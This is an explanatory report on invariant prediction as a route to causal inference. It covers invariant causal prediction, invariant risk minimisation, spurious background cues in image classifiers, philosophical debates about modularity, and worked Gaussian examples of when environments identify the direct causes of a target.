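# Invariant prediction and causal structure: when stability across environments identifies causes

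## What is an invariant prediction, and what does it have to do with causes?

Invariant prediction is an approach to causal inference that uses data from several settings, such as different hospitals, countries or experiments, to find prediction rules that stay the same in all of them. It relies on the fact that a rule predicting a variable from its direct causes keeps holding when other parts of the system change, as long as nothing interferes with how those causes produce the variable. Statisticians have used this property to infer causes where they cannot run careful experiments, and machine-learning researchers have used it to train models that should still work in settings with no training data.

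### Cows, camels and pooled data

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

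The beach cow example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, who gave such pictures to a commercial labelling service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The researchers also measured the effect with camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife from a fixed spot. Their classifier misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new pictures from the locations it had trained on and in 41.04% of pictures from other locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than twice the first. The scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

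Much larger training sets had not eliminated the problem by 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen vision-language models on pictures in which the background or a neighbouring object suggests a wrong answer. On computer-generated pictures of this kind, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% on ordinary pictures. The researchers built the test from another model's mistakes and kept the cases with a large drop in accuracy, so the figures establish that the weakness exists but give little indication of how often it matters. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, tends to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" when a picture contains railway tracks, whatever the object is. CLIP models also do markedly worse on a collection of photographs of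 animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass, according to the description of the collection in *SwordBench* (2026). However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that for some models the background alone cannot account for the gap.

Ordinary training can rely on an unreliable background because it pools data from different environments, which hides how the association varies between them. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand in green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Comparing the two collections shows that the link between cows and pasture changes, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Merging the collections in equal parts gives a figure of 85%, a strong association with no sign that it is unstable. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train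 a model, minimises the average error on the pooled data, so it uses the background as far as doing so lowers that average.

The merging is often deliberate. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, took digits that different writers had produced under different conditions and shuffled them so that the training and test data would contain similar mixes of writers. This makes the test fair under the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but it discards information about what all writers have in common and what is peculiar to some.

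### Equations, interventions and environments

To say which relations ought to stay the same, one needs a model of how the data come about. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill, for the moment without noise:

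gas level = gas connected × gas knob
flame = gas level × igniter
meat cooked = flame × meat on

In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. The models considered here have no loops, so no variable affects itself through others. The parents, or direct causes, of a variable Y are the variables on the right-hand side of its equation, written PA(Y). The flame's parents are the gas level and the igniter. The descendants of a variable are those it affects, directly or through others, so the flame and the cooked meat are descendants of the gas level. (The Encyclopedia also counts each variable as its own descendant, but this report doesn't, because that would be awkward later.) Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. The knob affects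 the flame only through the gas level, but in a model that leaves the gas level out, the knob is a direct cause of the flame.

In statistical work, each equation also has a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. Researchers usually assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. This is a substantial assumption because it excludes hidden confounders, which are unobserved common causes of a feature and the variable being predicted. An equation together with the distribution of its noise is called a mechanism.

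An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat cooks differently, but the knob and the gas level stay the same. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) consider both this type of intervention, which fixes a variable at a value, and a gentler type, which keeps the equation and only rescales or shifts its noise. They regard the gentler type as more realistic in some applications. In biology, for example, knocking out one gene may unintentionally disturb several others. An intervention may also change the coefficients in an equation.

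An environment is a setting for collecting data, with its own joint distribution of the features and the target Y (the variable to predict). In the model, the environments are the same system under different interventions, and one of them may be the system without any intervention. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the examples of ten countries and of successive blocks of time in economic data. The analyst doesn't need to know which mechanisms differ between environments, or why, but does need to assume that the target's own mechanism is the same in all of them. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) calls this assumption modularity and defines it as no environment changing the equation of Y or the distribution of its noise. The environments may still change the values of Y's parents, and therefore the values that Y typically takes, but not how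 Y responds to its parents.

### One cause and one effect

A model with three variables is enough to show most of what follows. Write N(0, v) for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and let

X1 ~ N(0, s²)
Y = X1 + N(0, 1)
X2 = Y + N(0, t²)

with independent noise terms. X1 is a cause of the target Y and X2 an effect of it. One may think of X1 as exposure to a pollutant, Y as inflammation of the lungs and X2 as the reading of an imperfect test for inflammation. Environment A has s² = 1 and t² = 1. In environment B exposure varies more from person to person, with s² = 4. Environment C has the same people as A but a worse test, with t² = 4. The equation for Y and its noise are the same everywhere. (Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar model, in which the noise of Y changes as well.)

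We can now predict Y by linear regression from one feature at a time. The regression coefficient is the covariance of the feature with Y divided by the variance of the feature. For X1 the coefficient is s²/s², which is 1 for any s². For X2 it is (s² + 1)/(s² + 1 + t²), which depends on both s² and t², the quantities that differ between the environments.

| Environment | s² | t² | Coefficient of Y on X1 | Coefficient of Y on X2 |
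|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |

The second rule changes between environments because it infers backwards, from the test reading to the inflammation. The right weight for a reading depends on how accurate the test is and on how much inflammation varies among the people who take it. A change of equipment alters the accuracy, and a change of population alters the variation, even though the biology that links exposure to inflammation stays the same. X2 is therefore an unstable feature, one whose relation to the target changes between environments. Pooling the three environments in equal parts gives a coefficient of 1 for X1 and 3/5 for X2. The value 3/5 is wrong in all three environments, but this can't be seen from the pooled coefficient alone.

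Formally, a set S of features is invariant if the whole distribution of Y given those features, not just the coefficients, is the same in every environment. This is written Y ⊥ E | X_S, where E is the environment label. Once the features in S are known, the label gives no further information about Y. The set {X1} is invariant because Y given X1 = x is normal with mean x and variance 1 in A, B and C. The set {X2} is not invariant. Some methods compare only the average of Y given the features, which Patel points out is a strictly weaker condition.

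### From causes to stability, and back

"Causal" and "stable" have different meanings, although the example can make them seem interchangeable. Two separate claims connect them, and the evidence for each claim is quite different.

If the mechanism that determines Y is the same in every environment, then the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same too, so predictions of Y from those causes are stable. Bühlmann traces this result to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and calls the proof trivial, since the distribution depends only on the equation for Y and its noise, and both are assumed not to change. The hard part is determining whether that assumption holds for a given dataset.

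The reverse claim, that stable predictions reveal causes, does not follow from the forward one. Suppose a researcher has data from environment A and from a second hospital with the same population and the same test. The coefficient of Y on X2 is then 2/3 in both, so X2 looks as stable as X1. Peters and colleagues note that when all environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset of the features yields a stable rule. Varied environments help, but even then certain larger sets are usually invariant along with the set of direct causes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) states that the true parents must give an invariant distribution, whereas a set that gives one is only "a natural candidate" for the parents. The forward claim does imply that if the target's mechanism is unchanged and a set of features is not invariant,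 that set is not the full set of direct causes.

According to Bühlmann, nobody seriously pursued the reverse claim until Peters and colleagues did, perhaps because large and varied collections of data have only recently made it easy to check for invariance. The claim is attractive in practice because, as *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) explains, differences between environments can mimic the effect of an outside intervention that nobody has carried out. But Bühlmann thinks the direct causes typically are not identifiable without very many environments or further assumptions about the equations. A quantity is identifiable if the distributions in the given environments determine it, so that unlimited data from those environments would reveal it.

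People also use invariance for different purposes, and some want to find causes. Bühlmann describes a study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* in which the target is the time until flowering and the features are the activity levels of 21,326 genes. The task is to predict how knocking out a single gene affects flowering. A gene whose activity merely reflects the approach of flowering would be useless for this task, however well it predicted the date in undisturbed plants. Others want good predictions in new environments, such as countries where they have no data. Someone who sorts photographs of cows wants the right label even when the cow is on a beach, and may not care about causes.

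Stability can be valuable even where the causal question has no clear answer. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It holds across experimental conditions and predicts well, yet it is hard to say which quantity causes the others. In one important case, the aims of predicting stably and finding causes do lead to the same rule. Bühlmann shows for linear models that the causal rule has the smallest worst-case risk (the largest expected error over all the new environments) if those environments may change the features in any way and to any degree but leave the mechanism of Y alone. How closely real changes of environment resemble this case is an empirical question.

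Invariant causal prediction (ICP), Peters and colleagues' method for finding causes, tests every set of features for invariance and reports only the features that all the passing sets share. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a training method for prediction in new environments. It looks for a representation of the data on which the same prediction rule is optimal in every training environment. IRM is meant for data such as photographs, where the raw features are pixels and no single pixel is a plausible cause of anything.

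## Why do direct causes give a stable prediction, and which other variables do?

The proof of the forward claim, that direct causes give stable predictions, needs three premises:

- The mechanism of Y is the same in every environment.
- The noise of Y is independent of the parents of Y in every environment.
- The features include all the parents of Y.

Write the target's equation as Y = f(PA(Y), U), where U is the noise, and suppose that the parents take the value x. The target is then f(x, U). Because U is independent of the parents, learning that they equal x does not change the distribution of U. For any environment e and any range of values R, therefore,

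P_e(Y in R | PA(Y) = x) = P(f(x, U) in R)

The label e appears only on the left because neither f nor the distribution of U depends on the environment, so PA(Y) is an invariant set. The equality only concerns values of the parents that occur. If everybody at one hospital had low exposure to a pollutant and everybody at another had high exposure, there is no common value of x at which to compare the hospitals. Patel regards invariance as meaningful only where the environments overlap.

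Bühlmann proves the result for equations of any form, and Proposition 1 of Peters and colleagues is the linear case. Their version lets environments differ in many ways outside Y's own equation, even in how the arrows connect the other variables. The noise of Y has to be independent only of the noise of its direct and indirect causes. The result also holds with some feedback loops among the features, as long as no loop passes through Y.

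The proof fails if any premise is false. If inflammation responds more strongly to exposure at one hospital than at another, f differs between them. If a hidden confounder affects both exposure and inflammation, x carries information about U, and this information may differ between environments.

To see why the features must include all the parents, suppose that inflammation also depends on smoking, which nobody recorded, and that smoking is unrelated to exposure. The variance of Y given exposure is then 1 plus the variance that smoking contributes, which is larger in a population that mixes heavy smokers and non-smokers than in one where hardly anyone smokes. So the set {X1} isn't invariant, even though exposure is a direct cause of Y. As Patel stresses, invariance is a property of a set of features, not of each feature separately. An indirect cause also can't safely replace a direct one,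 because an environment may change the link between the two.

### Autonomy

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists were already discussing the premise that a mechanism stays the same when its surroundings change. Haavelmo, borrowing a term from Ragnar Frisch, called a relation autonomous if it keeps holding when other parts of the system change. In 1944 he gave the example of a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could accurately measure the relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it might break down after a change to any working part of the car. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are much more autonomous because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others.

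In Haavelmo's account, the wider the class of changes a relation survives, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining several others is never more autonomous than any of them, and is usually less so. In the lung example, the regression of Y on X2 is such a combination. It depends on the mechanisms of all three variables, whereas the regression of Y on X1 depends only on how inflammation arises.

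Another of Haavelmo's examples shows how a dependable pattern can mislead. In a simple model of an economy, prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and a higher interest rate slows the rise by discouraging borrowing and encouraging saving. Suppose the banks raise the interest rate whenever lending exceeds saving. Prices and interest rates will then rise together while this policy lasts. But if the banks relied on the pattern and cut the rate to bring prices down, prices would rise faster. Comparing any number of environments won't reveal the problem if the banks follow the same policy in all of them.

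Haavelmo thought that no formal procedure could identify the autonomous relations, and that finding them was an art requiring intuition and knowledge of the facts. Invariant prediction replaces part of this judgement with a comparison of environments, but the assumption about the target's own mechanism still has to come from knowledge of the subject.

Peters and colleagues trace the idea from Haavelmo through the economist John Aldrich to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this later literature it is often called modularity, meaning that when an intervention replaces one equation, all the others stay the same. The philosopher James Woodward connects it to the meaning of causal claims, which he thinks either are, or immediately imply, claims about what would happen to the effect if someone manipulated the cause.

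### Can mechanisms always change separately?

Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that some causal systems are not modular, contrary to what some authors hold. In the version of modularity she attacks, every effect in a system has a cause of its own, which can move that effect to any value without directly affecting anything else. Her counterexample is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit and releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit. The lever therefore causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing in a working toaster could move the rack separately. She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a sealed case that nobody can penetrate without disturbing every part at once. If modularity were universal, either nobody could build such a device or the processes inside it would not be causal,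 and Cartwright finds neither conclusion plausible.

Cartwright discusses a reply by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues that the cause people name is rarely the complete cause. The rack's movement also depends on the bolts and on the absence of disturbances, and these need not affect the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of the design that makes the lever move the rack, not a cause operating within the toaster. In her view, disturbances don't support Hausman's reply either, because they often destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires an influence that adds to the existing one.

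Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the closely related causal Markov condition, which states that once a variable's direct causes are known, its other non-descendants give no further information about it. They argue that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is already committed to this condition. After further criticism from Cartwright, they accepted in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that their argument had gaps, and reconstructed it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition would conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

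The reconstruction did not end the dispute. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) called the proof invalid. She also objected that its premise is that a relation that passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the argument invalid as stated, and its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition. Reformulating modularity would make the argument valid, but according to the paper, the result would probably offer little new insight. It therefore seems unsafe to treat modularity as part of what "cause" means.

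The forward claim requires only that the actual differences between the environments leave the target's mechanism unchanged, which is a much weaker condition than universal modularity. If the toasters from two factories differ only in their sensors, the rack follows the lever in the same way in both, even if no one could move the rack separately from the lever. Cartwright's examples are still a useful warning, because a change to one part of a tightly built system may well alter another. For example, a factory that switches to a different lever may also attach it differently. A general theory of causation can't settle whether this has happened, because the answer depends on the particular system.

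### The environment as a node in the graph

The proof above covers only the set of parents. To check other sets, one can add the environment label E to the causal graph and draw an arrow from E to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. Since the mechanism of Y is the same everywhere, there is no arrow from E to Y. In the lung example, exposure varies more in environment B and the test is worse in C, so the graph is

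E → X1 → Y → X2 ← E

where both E's are the same node. By a rule called d-separation, one can often read off the graph whether a set S is invariant (Y ⊥ E | X_S). A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. What matters is how the arrows meet at the variables in between:

- If the path runs straight through a variable (→ M →) or leaves it in both directions (← M →), including M in S blocks the path. In the gas grill, for example, the position of the knob gives no more information about the flame once the gas level is known.
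- If two arrows meet head to head (→ M ←), M is a collider and blocks the path by default. Including M or any of its descendants in S removes the block. The gas level and the igniter are unrelated in themselves, but if the gas is on and there is no flame, the igniter must be off.

For models without loops and with independent noise, it is a theorem that Y and E are independent given S if S blocks every path between them. An open path normally makes Y and E dependent given S, but influences along different paths can cancel exactly. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

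Two paths connect E and Y in the lung example. Including X1 in S blocks the path E → X1 → Y. The collider X2 blocks the path E → X2 ← Y as long as X2 is not in S. An invariant set must therefore contain X1 and leave out X2, so {X1} should be the only one.

Direct calculation gives the same answer. The table lists the coefficients from regressing Y on each set of features and the residual variance of Y.

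| Features | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 2 | variance 5 | variance 2 | No |
| X1 | coefficient 1, variance 1 | coefficient 1, variance 1 | coefficient 1, variance 1 | Yes |
| X2 | coefficient 2/3, variance 2/3 | coefficient 5/6, variance 5/6 | coefficient 1/3, variance 4/3 | No |
| X1 and X2 | coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, variance 1/2 | coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, variance 1/2 | coefficients 4/5 and 1/5, variance 4/5 | No |

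The last row combines two sources of information about inflammation. Exposure predicts it with an error variance of 1, and the test measures it with an error variance of t². Weighting each by its precision gives the best prediction, (t²X1 + X2)/(1 + t²), with a remaining variance of t²/(1 + t²). Both expressions depend on the test's error variance but not on the spread of exposure, s², so they are the same in A and B but different in C.

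The first row shows why the definition of invariance refers to the whole distribution. The average of Y is 0 in all three environments, but its variance changes, so a method that compared only averages would wrongly accept the empty set. Comparing only coefficients can also fail. In a hospital with s² = 3 and t² = 2, the coefficient of Y on X2 would be 2/3, just as in A, but the remaining variance would be 4/3 instead of 2/3.

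Peters and colleagues give a real example of the same kind from gene-knockout experiments in yeast. Nobody had knocked out the gene YMR321C, but its activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set is not invariant. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the researchers found no significant difference. This makes YPL273W a candidate cause but doesn't establish that it is one, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none.

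Using both features gives the smallest error in every environment if the coefficients are right for that environment. Applying the coefficients from A in C gives an error variance of 5/4, which is higher than the 1 from using exposure alone.

### Invariant sets other than the parents

In the example, the parents are the only invariant set because there are only two features and the three environments change both. With more features or fewer changes, other sets are also invariant.

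The most common case is a set that contains all of Y's parents and some of its other non-descendants. Suppose the hospitals also record Z, the distance from each patient's home to a busy road, which affects inflammation only through exposure. The set {X1, Z} is invariant because Z adds nothing to the prediction once exposure is known.

This holds for any set that contains every parent of Y and no descendant of Y, because conditioning on such a set blocks every path between Y and E in the graph. If a path leaves Y through a parent, that parent blocks it, because the parent is in the set and has an arrow pointing to Y. If a path leaves Y through an effect, it follows the arrows at first, but it must meet an arrow pointing the other way before it reaches E, because no arrow points into E. The variable where the two arrows meet is a collider and a descendant of Y. Neither it nor any of its descendants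 is in the set, so it blocks the path.

Patel proves the same result from the Markov condition that Hausman and Woodward defend. That condition can be proved for any structural causal model with independent noise and no loops, so Cartwright's doubts are about whether such a model describes the real system.

Patel allows environments to rearrange the arrows among the other variables, so a feature must be a non-descendant of Y in every environment, not just in the usual one. Suppose exercise is normally unrelated to inflammation, but the doctors at one hospital advise patients with inflamed lungs to exercise less. At that hospital exercise is an effect of Y, so adding it to exposure can destroy the invariance.

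Effects of Y can also belong to an invariant set if the environments do not change their mechanisms. The test is equally accurate in A and B, so with data from only these two environments, there is no arrow from E to X2. The set {X1, X2} is then invariant, with both coefficients equal to 1/2 in each environment. X2 alone is still not invariant, because its coefficient changes with the spread of exposure.

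Including X2 causes more trouble than including Z. The coefficient of Z is zero, so including it doesn't change the predictions. X2 has a nonzero coefficient and improves the predictions as long as the test stays the same, but the researcher could not foresee the problem in C from the data from A and B.

An invariant set can also lack a parent. With data from only A and C, exposure and inflammation each have the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set is invariant, as is {X1}. Environments B and C are enough to single out {X1}, because they differ in both exposure and the test.

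### Which sets are invariant in general?

Patel's 2026 preprint gives an exact description of the invariant sets. Besides modularity, it makes two assumptions about the environments. *Parent activation* requires that for every set that leaves out at least one parent of Y, the distribution of Y given the set differs between some pair of environments. *Descendant activation* requires the same for every set that contains a descendant of Y. Under these assumptions, a set S is invariant if and only if

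PA(Y) ⊆ S and S contains no descendant of Y

The set of parents is then the unique smallest invariant set. It is also the intersection of all invariant sets, which is what ICP computes. Environments A and B together violate descendant activation, and A and C together violate parent activation. All three together satisfy both conditions.

The theorem is correct, with the qualification about environments that create new effects of Y, but only half of it is substantive. Every set of the described form is invariant, and this follows from the Markov condition. The other half, that no other set is invariant, restates the two activation assumptions, which rule out all other sets by definition. Patel acknowledges assuming the necessary variety of environments rather than deriving it from anything more basic. Separating the two assumptions is still useful because different datasets will violate different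 ones.

Patel also checked the description on simulated data from eight random models, each with eight features, three of them parents of Y. Sets of the parents plus one other non-descendant passed the test for invariance in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the sample size. With 1,000 or more observations, the test rejected every set made up of only some of the parents and every descendant on its own. Since Patel built the models to satisfy the assumptions, these results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real environments are varied enough.

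Parent activation can fail even when the environments change every parent. Suppose inflammation has a ceiling, and heavy smoking in one environment brings almost everybody close to it. Differences in exposure then hardly affect inflammation in that environment. Patel describes this kind of saturation and rules it out with a condition similar to faithfulness. The causal graph does not guarantee this condition, and researchers can't check it from the data.

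The preprint also suggests a more concrete condition that is supposed to be sufficient for parent activation: some environment shifts the distribution of each parent given the other parents, and the shift does not cancel out before it reaches Y. This seems too weak. Consider the chain Z → X1 → Y, with

Z ~ N(0, v)
X1 = Z + N(0, 1)
Y = X1 + N(0, 1)

and two environments with v = 1 and v = 4. The variance of the only parent, X1, rises from 2 to 5 and that of Y from 3 to 6, so the shift clearly reaches the target. But given Z, the target is normal with mean Z and variance 2 in both environments. The set {Z} is therefore invariant although it doesn't contain the parent. Neither {Z} nor {X1} contains the other, so there is no unique smallest invariant set, and their intersection is empty. To rule out {Z}, an environment would have to change the mechanism of X1 itself, for example by giving some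 patients air filters.

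## When do the environments single out the direct causes?

When several sets of features are invariant, a researcher who doesn't know the causal graph can't tell which one is the set of parents. ICP avoids the choice by reporting only the features that all the invariant sets share. Suppose that the data are unlimited, so that the invariant sets are known without error, and let S_ICP be their intersection.

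### What the intersection guarantees

If the premises of the forward claim hold, PA(Y) is invariant, so it is on the list. S_ICP is the intersection of all the sets on the list, so S_ICP ⊆ PA(Y), and every feature ICP returns is a direct cause. The proof doesn't need linear equations or faithfulness, and it holds however many sets containing effects of Y are also on the list.

The guarantee is one-sided because the answer may omit some or all of the parents. With a single environment, the answer is always empty. The distribution of Y cannot differ between environments when there is only one, so the empty set is on the list and the intersection is empty. Adding environments can enlarge the answer but never shrink it. A set that is invariant across five environments is also invariant across any three of them, so new environments can remove sets from the list but never add any. Intersecting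 fewer sets gives a result that is at least as large. PA(Y) stays on the list as long as the new environments do not change Y's mechanism.

In the lung example, environments A and B differ in how much exposure varies, and their invariant sets are {X1} and {X1, X2}. ICP returns the intersection, {X1}, which is correct even though X2 is an effect. Environments A and C differ in the quality of the test, and their invariant sets are ∅ and {X1}, so ICP returns the empty set. With all three environments, only {X1} is invariant.

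The list contains information that the intersection discards. Since PA(Y) is on the list, a feature that appears in no invariant set cannot be a parent. A and C therefore rule out the test reading X2 as a direct cause of inflammation, but don't settle whether exposure is one. With A and B, we can conclude that exposure is a direct cause, but the role of the test reading remains open.

A researcher with a single dataset can sometimes make environments by splitting it. A random split is useless because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting by a variable that Y does not affect can work, and Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils, where Y is whether the pupil later obtained a bachelor's degree. They put pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college in one environment and the rest in the other. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes,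 1,565 passed the test for invariance, yet they still found significant effects for the pupil's test score and for whether the father lacked a college degree. They had to assume that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree, which is open to doubt because a nearby college lets students save money by living at home.

### Which interventions are enough?

Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues gives three conditions, each of which is sufficient for S_ICP = PA(Y). It applies to linear models with Gaussian noise, no loops and no unobserved variables, and one of the environments must be the undisturbed system. The conditions are:

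- **Fixed values.** For every feature, some environment fixes that feature alone, at a value other than its mean in the undisturbed system.
- **Changed noise.** For every feature, some environment changes the noise of that feature alone. It may multiply the noise by a factor whose mean square is not 1, or add a shift that varies or has a non-zero mean.
- **Simultaneous random changes.** There is only one environment besides the undisturbed system, and it multiplies the noise of every feature by a random factor. The factors are independent of one another and have continuous distributions. Random shifts also work, and the coefficients in the features' equations may change too.

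The proof for fixed values is short. Suppose that a set S lacks a parent of Y but is invariant, so that one regression of Y on S holds in every environment. Let R be its residual. Substituting the equation for Y gives

R = Σ α_k X_k + U

where U is the noise of Y and α_k is the true coefficient of X_k minus its coefficient in the regression. At least one α_k is non-zero, namely that of the missing parent. Among the features with non-zero α_k, choose one that does not affect any of the others, and call it X_j. In the environment that fixes X_j alone at the value a, the other terms keep their distribution, so the mean of R changes by α_j(a − E[X_j]). This is not zero, so S is not invariant after all.

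The third condition works because R is normal in the undisturbed system but not in the other environment, so its distribution can't be the same in both. In the other environment, R is a sum of two independent parts, one of which is a normal variable multiplied by a random factor. That product is not normal if the factor has a continuous distribution, and by a theorem of Harald Cramér, a sum of two independent parts is normal only if both parts are.

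The first two conditions require about as many environments as features, which can mean thousands in genetics. The third requires only one crude disturbance, such as gene knockouts with many side effects. But the disturbance must affect every feature without changing the mechanism of Y, and that may be hard to justify when the researcher has little control over the experiment.

All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Theorem 3 describes a case in which one intervention on one feature is enough. It assumes that every other parent of Y has an arrow to the youngest parent, meaning the one that does not affect any other parent, directly or indirectly. If one environment has an intervention on the youngest parent alone, then S_ICP = PA(Y) for generic coefficients and noise variances. "Generic" means that the exceptions have probability zero if these numbers are drawn from a continuous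 distribution. As in Theorem 2, the intervention must fix the feature at a value other than its mean or change the mean or variance of its noise.

To see how this works, suppose that inflammation has two direct causes. W is the time a patient spends working outdoors. It raises exposure X1 and also irritates the lungs through cold air. Measuring everything from its average, let

W ~ N(0, u)
X1 = W + N(0, v)
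Y = X1 + W + N(0, 1)

The undisturbed system has u = v = 1. A second environment could raise v, the noise of exposure, to 3, or raise u, the spread of outdoor work, to 3.

| Features | Undisturbed | v = 3 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 6 | variance 8 | variance 14 |
| W | coefficient 2, variance 2 | coefficient 2, variance 4 | coefficient 2, variance 2 |
| X1 | coefficient 3/2, variance 3/2 | coefficient 5/4, variance 7/4 | coefficient 7/4, variance 7/4 |
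| W and X1 | coefficients 1 and 1, variance 1 | coefficients 1 and 1, variance 1 | coefficients 1 and 1, variance 1 |

Exposure (X1) is the youngest parent. Changing its noise leaves {W, X1} as the only invariant set, so ICP finds both causes without any intervention on outdoor work (W). Changing W instead has a larger effect on inflammation but is less informative, because {W} and {W, X1} are both invariant and ICP finds only W.

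### Why disturbing causes and disturbing effects do different work

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give an exact formula for ICP's answer when faithfulness holds and nothing in the system affects the environment. A parent P of Y is in S_ICP if and only if the environments change

- the mechanism of P itself, or
- the mechanism of a direct effect of P that is also a direct or indirect cause of Y.

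The rules for blocking paths show why a parent of either kind belongs to every invariant set. If the environments change P itself, only P can block the path E → P → Y. If they instead change a variable A that P affects and that in turn affects Y, an invariant set must contain A or something between A and Y to block the path E → A → … → Y. But A is a collider on the path E → A ← P → Y, so including A or one of its descendants opens that path, and only P can then block it. This is why changing the noise of exposure also revealed the role of outdoor work.

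Changes to effects of Y do not appear in the formula. They can remove sets from ICP's list, and Peters and colleagues note that they can rule out the effects as parents, but under faithfulness they never add a feature to ICP's output. The same conclusion follows from the two assumptions in Patel's theorem. The intersection equals PA(Y) exactly when every invariant set contains all the parents, which is what parent activation requires. Descendant activation matters for knowing which sets are safe for prediction, but ICP does not need it to recover the parents.

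Theorem 2 nevertheless asks for interventions on the effects too. The reason is that it does not assume faithfulness, and without faithfulness an effect can stand in for a missing cause. Suppose that the pollutant also disturbs the lung test directly:

X1 ~ N(m, 1)
Y = X1 + N(0, 1)
X2 = X1 + Y + N(0, 1)

The two environments have m = 0 and m = 1, so everybody's exposure is one unit higher in the second. That raises the average of Y by 1 and the average of X2 by 2. The coefficient of Y on X2 is 1/2 in both environments, so the rise in X2 predicts the rise in Y exactly. Given X2, Y is normal with mean X2/2 and variance 1/2 in both environments, so {X2} is invariant. {X1} is also invariant, so ICP returns the empty set. If a third environment had a noisier test, {X2} and {X1, X2} would no longer be invariant, and ICP would return {X1}. With slightly different coefficients, the rise in X2 would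 not exactly predict the rise in Y, and the third environment would be unnecessary.

Because the choice of intervention matters so much, *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) proposes rules for selecting experiments one after another to reveal the direct causes in as few experiments as possible. Researchers who collect data from existing hospitals or countries can't choose their experiments this way.

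When the environments don't disturb the right variables, ICP should return fewer variables rather than incorrect ones. Patel simulated this by weakening and then removing the changes to the parents. The intersection's average score, where 1 means a perfect match with the true parents, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03, and its answers came close to the empty set.

### Effects that cancel out

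Disturbing every parent is not enough if the disturbances happen to leave no trace in Y. Peters and colleagues construct an example in which the target has two parents, here called X2 and X3 (both are causes, unlike the X2 of the lung example):

X2 = ε2
X3 = −X2 + ε3
Y = X2 + X3 + ε_Y

The noise terms ε2 and ε3 have the same distribution with mean 0. Besides the undisturbed system there are two environments, one of which fixes X2 at 0 and the other X3 at 0. Substituting the equations into one another gives

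- undisturbed: Y = X2 − X2 + ε3 + ε_Y = ε3 + ε_Y
- X2 fixed at 0: Y = ε3 + ε_Y
- X3 fixed at 0: Y = ε2 + ε_Y

Because ε2 and ε3 have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set is therefore invariant, so ICP reports no causes even though there was a separate intervention on each parent.

Two coincidences produce this result. First, X2 raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through X3, so fixing X2 makes no difference to Y. Second, fixing X3 removes the noise ε3 from Y but adds an equal amount of noise from ε2, because X2's effect through X3 no longer cancels its direct effect.

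The graph has open paths from E to Y through both parents, yet Y and E are independent. Faithfulness excludes this kind of cancellation. The example also shows why Theorem 2 requires values other than the mean. If the last environment had fixed X3 at 1, the average of Y there would have been 1, so the empty set would not have been invariant and {X2, X3} would have been the only invariant set.

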